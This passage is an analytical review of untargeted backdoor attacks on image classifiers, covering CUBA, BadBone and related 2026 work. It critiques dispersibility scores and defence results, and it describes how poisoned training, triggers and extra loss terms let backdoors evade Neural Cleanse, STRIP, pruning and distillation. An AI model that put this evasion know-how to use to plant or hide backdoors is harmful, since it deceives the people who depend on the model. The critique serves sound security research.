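Wu and Zhang derive the floor of 0.7 for ten classes to show that the 2024 attack, with a DS of 0.7325, barely spread its errors. But they do not correct for this floor in their own results, where 97.06% on CIFAR-100 looks better than 92.70% on CIFAR-10.

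One way to correct the scores is to rescale them so that the floor becomes 0 and the maximum becomes 1. Another is to calculate how many classes an attack would need to use equally to get the same score. An even split over $m$ of the $M$ classes has a DS of $1 - \sqrt{(1/m - 1/M)/M}$, which can be solved for $m$.

| Full-range attack | DS | Floor | Rescaled | Same score as an even split over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
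| MNIST | 0.907 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 5.4 of 10 classes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.927 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 6.5 of 10 classes |
| GTSRB | 0.985 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 31 of 43 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.971 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 10.4 of 100 classes |

GTSRB still ranks first, but CIFAR-100 drops from second place to roughly level with MNIST. The last column is less encouraging. An attack that used only ten of the hundred classes, all equally often, would have a DS of 97.0%, almost exactly the published figure. The real predictions are probably less regular, with a few classes predicted often and many rarely, but they are far from even.

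Rescaling only partly fixes the problem. With many classes, an even split over $m$ of them has a rescaled score of about $1 - 1/\sqrt{m}$, so four classes are enough to score 0.5 whether there are fifty in total or a thousand.

On CIFAR-10, the DS rises from 92.70% to 95.81% and then 98.39% as the attacker allows fewer classes, even though the errors are then spread over a smaller range. This is because DS measures how evenly an attack uses the classes it is allowed, and two classes are easier to balance than ten. With two classes, the formula reduces to $1 - |p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the share of either class. A DS of 98.39% is therefore a split of about 52 to 48, and the 93.43% on MNIST is about 57 to 43, both of which are good splits between only two classes.

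It is also unclear how Wu and Zhang computed the narrow-range scores. They let the allowed set differ from image to image, but the formula assumes a single set. If cats may become frogs or trucks and ships may become cats or dogs, the two groups could be scored separately, with two target classes each, or together, with four.

### Three perfect attacks, three measures

The floor can be corrected with arithmetic. The formula also leaves out the true class, which is harder to fix. The following table compares three flawless backdoors on a test set with ten equally common classes. Any wrong class counts as a success, and DS is computed over all the images together. The prediction dispersibility $D_p$ is the entropy of the predictions within each true class, averaged over the images.

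| Attack | ASR | $D_p$ | DS, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target | 90% | 0 | 0.7 |
| Next-class rule | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Random wrong class | 100% | 2.197 | 1 |

The single-target attack reaches only 90% because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Its DS is at its minimum and its $D_p$ is zero, so it counts as concentrated on both measures.

$D_p$ and the pooled DS give opposite results for the next-class rule. $D_p$ is zero because the true class determines every answer, but the pooled DS is perfect because each class receives exactly a tenth of the errors. No score computed from pooled predictions can distinguish the rule from the random attack, because the two produce identical totals. A pooled DS would therefore support the choice in *BadBone* to call both untargeted.

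Scoring each true class separately would fix this. The next-class rule would then get 0.7, and the random attack would get 0.967, or 1 if its targets exclude the true class.

DS has one advantage over $D_p$. It ignores failed attacks, so they cannot raise the score. However, DS alone does not measure how often the attack works. Ten successes in ten thousand attempts, one in each class, would score 1.

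### Did the published scores pool the classes?

The paper contains evidence both that the score pools predictions across true classes and that it is computed within each true class. For the full-range attack, Wu and Zhang set the number of target classes equal to the total number of classes. That suits pooled predictions, since every class is a wrong answer for some image. Within a single true class of CIFAR-10, only nine of the ten classes are possible targets.

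Only one score can be checked, the 0.7325 for the 2024 attack, and it covers a single source class instead of pooling several. Wu and Zhang present it alongside a bar chart of the model's predictions for 1,000 triggered images from class 1. The model put 890 in class 6, 97 in class 0, three in class 3 and two in class 5, and classified eight correctly. The 992 errors have a DS of 0.7327 with ten target classes, so the published score almost certainly comes from these images or very similar ones. The entropy of all 1,000 predictions is 0.40, less than a fifth of the maximum.

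If CUBA's scores are pooled, comparing them with 0.7325 is unfair, because the 2024 attack might have sent automobiles to one class, dogs to another and ships to a third. Each true class would then look as concentrated as class 1, even though the pooled score could be close to perfect.

If the 92.70% on CIFAR-10 is a separate score for each true class, and all ten classes scored about the same, then $D_p$ must lie between roughly 1.9 and 2.1. That would be a real success, because it is close to the 2.197 that a perfect attack could reach and far above the 1.264 of UBW-C.

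If the score is pooled, $D_p$ could still be as high as 2.1, but it could also be almost zero. For example, an attack could send each true class to one fixed wrong class, making every answer predictable from the true class. If three classes receive two true classes each, four receive one and three receive none, the pooled shares are 20%, 10% and 0%, and the DS is 92.3%, nearly the same as CUBA's.

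CUBA probably does not behave like that. Its flipped labels treat all wrong classes alike and penalize confident answers, so training does not push the network toward a fixed mapping. But the 2024 network sent automobiles to class 6 even though its training did not specify that mapping either. Wu and Zhang also plot the class probabilities for six triggered images, three automobiles and three dogs, which is too few to tell whether CUBA learned a fixed mapping. A ten-by-ten table of true against predicted classes would show whether it did.

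### Scattered errors or an image-wide trigger?

Wu and Zhang report that CUBA withstands five defences. Unlike the 2017 backdoor, CUBA spreads its errors across classes and uses a trigger that covers the whole image and changes from one image to the next. Either difference, or both, could explain the result. Two earlier attacks each have one of these features, which allows a rough comparison. The saliency maps in the last column come from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

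| Attack | Trigger | Errors | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small square | one class | recovers the trigger | very low entropy | on the trigger |
| UBW-P | small square | scattered | meaningless pattern | high entropy | mostly elsewhere |
| WaNet | whole image | one class | below the threshold | like a clean model | like a clean model |
| CUBA | whole image | scattered | below the threshold | as high as clean images or higher | like a clean image |

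Either feature alone was enough to get past these three checks, so CUBA's results cannot show that the scattering mattered. The comparison is also limited because the attacks come from different papers with different networks and settings. A proper test would be to train CUBA's image-wide trigger with a single target class and, separately, its flipped labels with a small square trigger, but Wu and Zhang report neither experiment.

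The CUBA paper credits the untargeted design for the attack's result against STRIP, a defence that blends a suspicious image with clean ones and looks for predictions that stay too certain. Nguyen and Tran explain their single-target attack's result differently, arguing that blending destroys the warp, so the network receives something close to an ordinary mixed image. Blending may also destroy CUBA's faint pattern. However, a triggered image should then have the same entropy as a clean one, and some of CUBA's triggered images have higher entropy. That excess probably comes from the flipped labels, which push each output towards uncertainty.

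A defender could also look for it. Gao and colleagues flag only low entropy, and they had reported that STRIP withstood an attacker who manipulated entropy. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) then describes how an attacker can evade the defence by retraining the model on blended images with random labels. This made the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap, but both were abnormally high compared with those of a clean model. To hide this, the attack needed extra loss terms, which CUBA lacks, to pull the entropies back to their original distribution. With these terms, it succeeded on 95.16% of triggered images, with a clean accuracy of 97.36%.

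Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small patch that leads to one class. CUBA's anomaly scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB were between 0.9 and 1.4, well under the threshold of 2. Wu and Zhang attribute this to the trigger, arguing that the defence handles large or complicated patterns badly. They do not mention the scattering of errors here and may be understating its contribution, since no single patch can lead to one class if the errors are spread across all of them.

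Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor even when its trigger covers the whole image. It detected Nguyen and Tran's warping attack when they trained the network in the ordinary way, because the network had learned stray pixel artefacts instead of the warp. The attack evaded detection only after they added training images with other random warps and correct labels, which forced the network to respond to one particular warp. CUBA has no equivalent step, so its scattered errors may have helped it evade Neural Cleanse.

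A backdoor attack does not need high dispersibility to pass tests against defenses. Nguyen and Tran also trained a version of their attack with the next-class rule, which gives it almost no dispersibility in the sense of $D_p$. It succeeded on 93.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and passed the tests against Neural Cleanse, STRIP and pruning.

There is less evidence on SentiNet. Wu and Zhang compare saliency maps for a picture of a ship, which the model labels "ship" without the trigger and "truck" with it, and find the maps hard to tell apart. But the saliency map is SentiNet's first step, and the paper gives no results for the second, in which the defence pastes the highlighted region onto other images. CUBA's image-wide trigger would probably evade detection at that step too, regardless of which wrong labels it causes.

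### Pruning, and two rows that do not add up

The pruning defence removes the parts of a network that barely activate on clean images, on the assumption that they contain the backdoor. Wu and Zhang pruned the last convolutional layer of their CIFAR-10 model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures under two definitions of success.

| Share pruned | Clean accuracy (%) | Published ASR (%) | Accuracy on triggered images if ASR is the share misclassified (%) | The same if ASR is relative to clean accuracy (%) |
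|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.41 | 99.61 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 86.59 | 88.44 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 76.68 | 64.05 | 36.0 | 27.6 |
| 70% | 34.78 | 48.98 | 51.0 | 17.7 |
| 90% | 25.28 | 17.48 | 82.5 | 20.9 |

The paper's formula defines ASR as the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies. The last two rows make no sense under that definition. With 90% of the layer removed, the network would misclassify three quarters of clean images but classify 82.5% of triggered images correctly, so adding the trigger would make it much more accurate. A network reduced to guessing among ten classes would misclassify about 90% of all images, with or without a trigger.

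A different definition may be behind this. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which introduced the defence, tested it on the untargeted traffic-sign backdoor from *BadNets* and defined success as

$$1 - \frac{A_{triggered}}{A_{clean}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. This is zero when the trigger makes no difference, however bad the network is. Applied to the CUBA table, it gives an accuracy of 17.7% on triggered images at 70% pruning and 20.9% at 90%, both below the clean accuracy, as one would expect. Counting only images that the pruned network classifies correctly without the trigger could also produce such low figures. Wu and Zhang mention no change of definition, so this remains a guess, and the rows may simply contain an error.

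The early rows are easier to trust and matter more to a defender. *Fine-Pruning* stops pruning once clean accuracy has fallen by more than four points. For CUBA, that happens between 10% and 30% pruning, when the attack still succeeds at least 88% of the time, so pruning alone does not stop it.

Wu and Zhang conclude that the backdoor and the normal task share the same neurons. That is plausible, but targeted backdoors can also share neurons with the normal task. In 2018, a pruning-aware attack on face recognition, with one fixed target, survived pruning until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

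The complete defence also fine-tunes the pruned network on clean images, but CUBA's clean accuracy of 25% suggests that this step was left out. Fine-tuning after pruning can make a large difference. On the traffic-sign backdoor, the two steps together cut the attack's success rate from 99.1% to 28.8% and raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%, while fine-tuning alone left the success rate at 92.1%.

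### Distillation

Neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the network to guide its repair, gave the most interesting of the five results:

| Epochs of repair | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.61 | 81.39 |
| 4 | 92.07 | 80.91 |
| 6 | 89.85 | 79.22 |
| 8 | 87.99 | 76.40 |
| 10 | 77.34 | 66.89 |

Even at the end, ordinary mistakes could account for only about 23 of the 67 points, so the backdoor would still flip 57% of the images that the network otherwise gets right.

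In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), the same method worked much better against other backdoors. It reduced the average success rate of six single-target attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Three of the six used triggers that covered the whole image, and all three ended below 5%. An all-to-all attack with a small patch fell from 79% to 9.7%. Neither an image-wide trigger nor a large number of target classes was enough for a backdoor to survive, so scattered errors are a plausible explanation for CUBA's survival. UBW-P, which used a small square trigger and random labels, also survived this defence in 2022.

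But the defence may not have been working properly. In the 2021 experiments, clean accuracy dipped and then recovered within a few epochs, whereas in the CUBA test it fell throughout, losing 16 points between the second epoch and the tenth. *Neural Attention Distillation* warns that the strength of the matching term must be tuned for each attack, and that setting it too high can destroy more than half of the network's accuracy. Wu and Zhang don't report the strength or the amount of clean data they used. They read the joint decline as a sign that the attack depends on the model's ability to classify clean images, but a badly tuned defence that damages the whole network would produce the same pattern.

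## Untargeted backdoors in shared pre-trained models, 2026

Wu and Zhang's attacker trains a classifier for one task and delivers it ready to use. Many users instead download a general-purpose network and adapt it to their own task, and the 2017 experiment with Swedish signs showed that this step can weaken a backdoor. *BadBone* describes an attack in which the attacker prepares for this by guessing the user's task and simulating the adaptation before releasing the network.

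### A border of pixels in place of retraining

The user adapts the downloaded network, called the backbone, through visual prompting, which freezes all of its weights and trains only a pattern of pixel values that the software adds to each image. In the main experiments, the backbone had been pre-trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, and the pattern was a border 30 pixels wide on images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The border has 69,840 trainable numbers, while ResNet-18, one of the backbones tested, has more than 11 million weights. One backbone can serve many tasks, each with its own border.

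The backbone still produces scores for ImageNet's thousand classes, so the user also needs a rule for matching them to the new classes. The researchers arbitrarily matched ten of the thousand outputs to the ten new classes and ignored the rest. For example, they matched CIFAR-10's "automobile" to ImageNet's class 1, goldfish, and trained the border so that pictures of cars raise the goldfish score. They concede that the attack may work less well on a user who chooses a different matching.

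### Rehearsing the user's training

The attacker needs images similar to the user's. For CIFAR-10, the researchers gave half of the training set to the attacker and the other half to the user. The attacker then alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker freezes the backbone and learns a border, as the user will do later. In the second, the attacker freezes the border and retrains the backbone for ten epochs on the loss

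$$L = \gamma L_{trigger} + \beta L_{clean} + \alpha L_{pre}$$

Each term is a standard cross-entropy loss, and all three weights are 1. $L_{trigger}$ covers 5,000 images with the border, the trigger and wrong labels. The trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel white square in the bottom right corner. $L_{clean}$ covers 5,000 images with the border, correct labels and no trigger. $L_{pre}$ covers 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images and preserves the backbone's original performance.

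The steps have to alternate because every change to the backbone changes which border suits it best. Two rounds were enough and took about 11.5 hours on one processor.

The clean term makes the backdoor depend on the trigger. When the researchers left it out of a targeted version of the attack, accuracy on images without the trigger fell to 10.5%, about the same as guessing. The network had presumably learned to respond to the border alone.

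### Dormant until the user adds a prompt

Someone who knows an ordinary backdoor's trigger can expose the backdoor by adding the trigger to a few images. *BadBone* aims for a stricter form of stealth, in which the network misbehaves only if an image carries both the learned border and the trigger. A tester who adds only the trigger should see nothing unusual in the released backbone.

To check this, the researchers put the white square on ImageNet images without a border. The clean and the backdoored ResNet-18 both misclassified 30.62% of them. The error rates were also identical for the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet-50 (24.16%) and of BiT-M-RN50 (26.44%), a similar network trained on more images.

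These figures are hard to believe. The clean ResNet-18 classifies 69.76% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and the backdoored one 65.93%, so the backdoored network misclassifies 34.07% even without the trigger. An error rate of 30.62% with the trigger would mean that the white square made it more accurate by 3.5 points. For ResNet-50, the improvement would be 4.0 points. Perhaps the researchers tested the clean networks twice by mistake. The backdoor may still be inactive without the border, but the loss doesn't train the network to ignore the trigger in that case, and this check cannot establish whether it does.

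The lost accuracy could also alert the user. On the 50,000 standard validation images, a drop of 3.8 points is almost 19 standard deviations, so anyone who compared the backbone's accuracy with the published figure for ResNet-18 would notice. An attacker could avoid the comparison by presenting the backbone as a new model.

Two targeted attacks apply a similar idea to users who retrain the network's weights. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the user's training in advance. Its attack succeeded less than 1% of the time before the user's training and more than 99% afterwards. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) adds a final stage, which the loss above lacks, that trains the network to ignore the trigger until release.

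### Errors that would have happened anyway

*BadBone* scores its untargeted attack by the misclassification rate, the share of triggered images that get any wrong class. It also reports a baseline, the same rate for a clean backbone with its own learned border. The table adds error rates on images without the trigger, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Misclassified (%) | Clean backbone, no trigger | Clean backbone, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
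|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.90 | 50.88 | 13.86 | 92.38 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 48.42 | 49.20 | 8.08 | 94.88 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN (house numbers) | 42.09 | 42.51 | 5.90 | 97.30 |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT (satellite images) | 24.32 | 25.16 | 3.80 | 95.52 |

As in the 2022 experiments, ordinary mistakes inflate the score. A border of pixels adapts a network only weakly, and even the clean ResNet-18 misclassifies half of the triggered images.

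Subtracting the baseline gives 41.5 points, which is the extra harm to a user who picked the backdoored network over the clean one. This figure understates the trigger's effect because the backdoored network is much better at CIFAR-10 than the clean one, since the attacker trained it on 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The backdoored network's error rate rises by 78.5 points when the trigger appears, so the trigger makes it misclassify at least 91% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. A better control would be a backbone retrained on the same clean images without the poisoned ones. The researchers trained such a network for their targeted experiments but did not publish its misclassification rate.

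A re-test of NeuBA, an older untargeted attack on pre-trained networks, shows that the raw misclassification rate can be misleading. Jin and colleagues measured a rate of 97.81% on aerial photographs before the user trained the network, but the network had not yet learned the 45 classes, and guessing among 45 classes is wrong 97.78% of the time. After training, the rate was 7.46%. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the retrained network misclassified 15.66% of triggered images and 15.61% of clean ones, so the trigger had almost no effect.

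NeuBA relies on part of the network staying frozen, but Jin and colleagues retrained the whole network. In visual prompting, the user never changes the backbone, so an attacker can count on its weights staying frozen.

### The next class or a random one

The attacker in *BadBone* can label the triggered images by the next-class rule or with random wrong labels. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the misclassification rate was 92.38% with the next-class rule and 65.06% with random labels. Clean accuracy was also lower with random labels, at 81.76% against 86.14%. By the same calculation as before, the random version makes the network misclassify at least 57% of the images it would otherwise get right, compared with at least 91% for the next-class rule.

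Part of the reason is probably that the probability of the true class has to drop further with random labels before the prediction changes. Under the next-class rule, the main alternative for a triggered cat image is "deer", which becomes the prediction as soon as the probability of "cat" drops below about 50%. With random labels, the remaining probability is spread over nine classes. If it is spread evenly, "cat" remains the prediction until its probability drops below 10%. A network that has only partly learned the backdoor will therefore misclassify many triggered images under the next-class rule but few with random labels.

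Inconsistent poisoning may also take longer to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports a comparable effect for triggers: networks learned poisoned images more slowly when each had one of four triggers chosen at random than when all had the same trigger. But random labels succeeded on 92.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images in 2022, when Li, Bai and colleagues trained networks from scratch. The brief retraining here, at a low learning rate, may not have been enough for the networks to learn from random labels.

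The researchers used the stronger rule for their main results, including everything in the table above, and still call the attack untargeted.

### Two meanings of "untargeted"

In the broad usage, an attack is untargeted if any wrong prediction counts as success. Karayalçin and colleagues use the term this way, for attacks that "aim to cause incorrect predictions in general". The next-class attack qualifies because its score does not depend on which wrong class the network predicts.

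The narrow usage also requires that nobody has fixed the wrong answer in advance. The next-class attack is therefore targeted under this usage, as it is under Gu and colleagues' 2017 definition. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that several organisations train together, comes close to the narrow usage. It defines an attack as untargeted if its wrong predictions "do not consistently correspond to a specific label". This wording doesn't settle how to classify the next-class attack, because its errors cover all ten classes overall, but every triggered cat is supposed to be labelled a deer.

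Only a fixed rule lets an attacker predict the answer from the true class. The misclassification rate does not measure this difference, and the researchers do not report how often the next-class network gave the next class.

Spread is not measured either, but the success rates limit it. If every error followed the rule, $D_p$ for the next-class version could be at most 0.27. The random version could reach 2.08 despite failing on a third of the images. The next-class version, which has the better published score, may therefore be far less dispersible.

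### When the attacker has different pictures

An attacker may not have images from the user's dataset. To test this case, the researchers prepared ResNet-18 with STL-10, a set of larger photographs with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, and then learned a border on CIFAR-10 as a user would. The targeted attack still succeeded on 97.64% of triggered images, but the untargeted misclassification rate fell to 74.74%.

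That is 23.9 points above the clean backbone's 50.88%. Clean accuracy was now only 46.58%, below the clean backbone's 54.10%, so higher accuracy no longer disguised the attack. The backdoored network misclassified 53.42% of images without the trigger, so the trigger added 21.3 points.

The trigger evidently failed to activate the backdoor on many images, since poor recognition alone can't account for the weaker attack's misclassification rate of 74.74%. If the network always answered with the class after the one it recognised, it would be right only when it mistook an image for the class before the true one. If its mistakes were evenly spread, this would happen about 6% of the time, for a misclassification rate of 94%.

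### Defences and the version they faced

The researchers tested six defences on CIFAR-10 models, but only four on the untargeted version. Where the table lists three values, they are for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and BiT-M-RN50, in that order.

| Defence | Untargeted (next class) | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly score (alarm above 2) | 1.28, 1.37, 1.45 | 1.13, 1.37, 1.03 |
| ABS, verdict | all clean | all clean |
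| MNTD, share of 50 detectors that raise an alarm | 6%, 40%, 100% | 2%, 2%, 98% |
| Neural attention distillation, success rate on ResNet-50 | 94.88% → 86.72% | 98.66% → 99.10% |
| CLP and D-BR | not tested | ResNet-18 only |

ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that control the output, and MNTD trains its detectors on 200 clean and 200 backdoored example networks. The researchers attribute the failures to the backdoor staying dormant without a border, but this cannot explain the results for Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, which the researchers ran on the network with its learned border in place. The lack of a single target class may have helped the untargeted version evade Neural Cleanse, but the targeted version also evaded it.

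MNTD flagged the untargeted version of each network more often than the targeted one, and all 50 detectors flagged the untargeted BiT-M-RN50. Without results for a clean BiT-M-RN50, it is unclear whether they detected the backdoor or would flag any network of that type.

The researchers ran neural attention distillation on the backbone without a border, using the same 50,000 ImageNet images on which the attacker had already trained the backbone to behave normally. Those images provided little training signal to change the weights behind the backdoor. A stronger test would have used clean CIFAR-10 images with a border, which a user of visual prompting has.

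CLP removed the targeted backdoor, but the researchers count it as a failure because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 52.10%. An honestly trained ResNet-18 reaches only 54.10%, so most of the lost accuracy was accuracy the attacker had added. Nobody has reported whether CLP also works on the untargeted version.

### Other attacks from 2026

In object detection, "untargeted" covers even more kinds of attack. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary mug as the trigger and pursued six goals: making the detector misclassify, miss or invent objects, each in a targeted and an untargeted form. One of its main measures, the success rate averaged over 144 trigger positions, shows whether the mug works wherever it appears in the image, but not how the wrong labels spread over the classes. Spread does not apply to vanishing objects, the main goal of *BadDet+*, because an object that the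 detector misses gets no class.

Jin and colleagues scored NeuBA by its misclassification rate and by how often the trigger changed an image's predicted class to one chosen class. Neither figure measures dispersibility, and a successful attack on their tissue slides could not have had any because the slides have only two classes.

An attacker can also scatter errors across classes without giving up control of the output. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plants a separate, nearly invisible trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and reports success rates of up to 91.3% with poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, or about two images per class. Each trigger has a fixed target class, and the success rate counts only images classified as that target, so the attack is targeted under either usage. But an attacker who picked a trigger at random for each image would produce errors across all the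 classes, and could still force a particular answer when needed.
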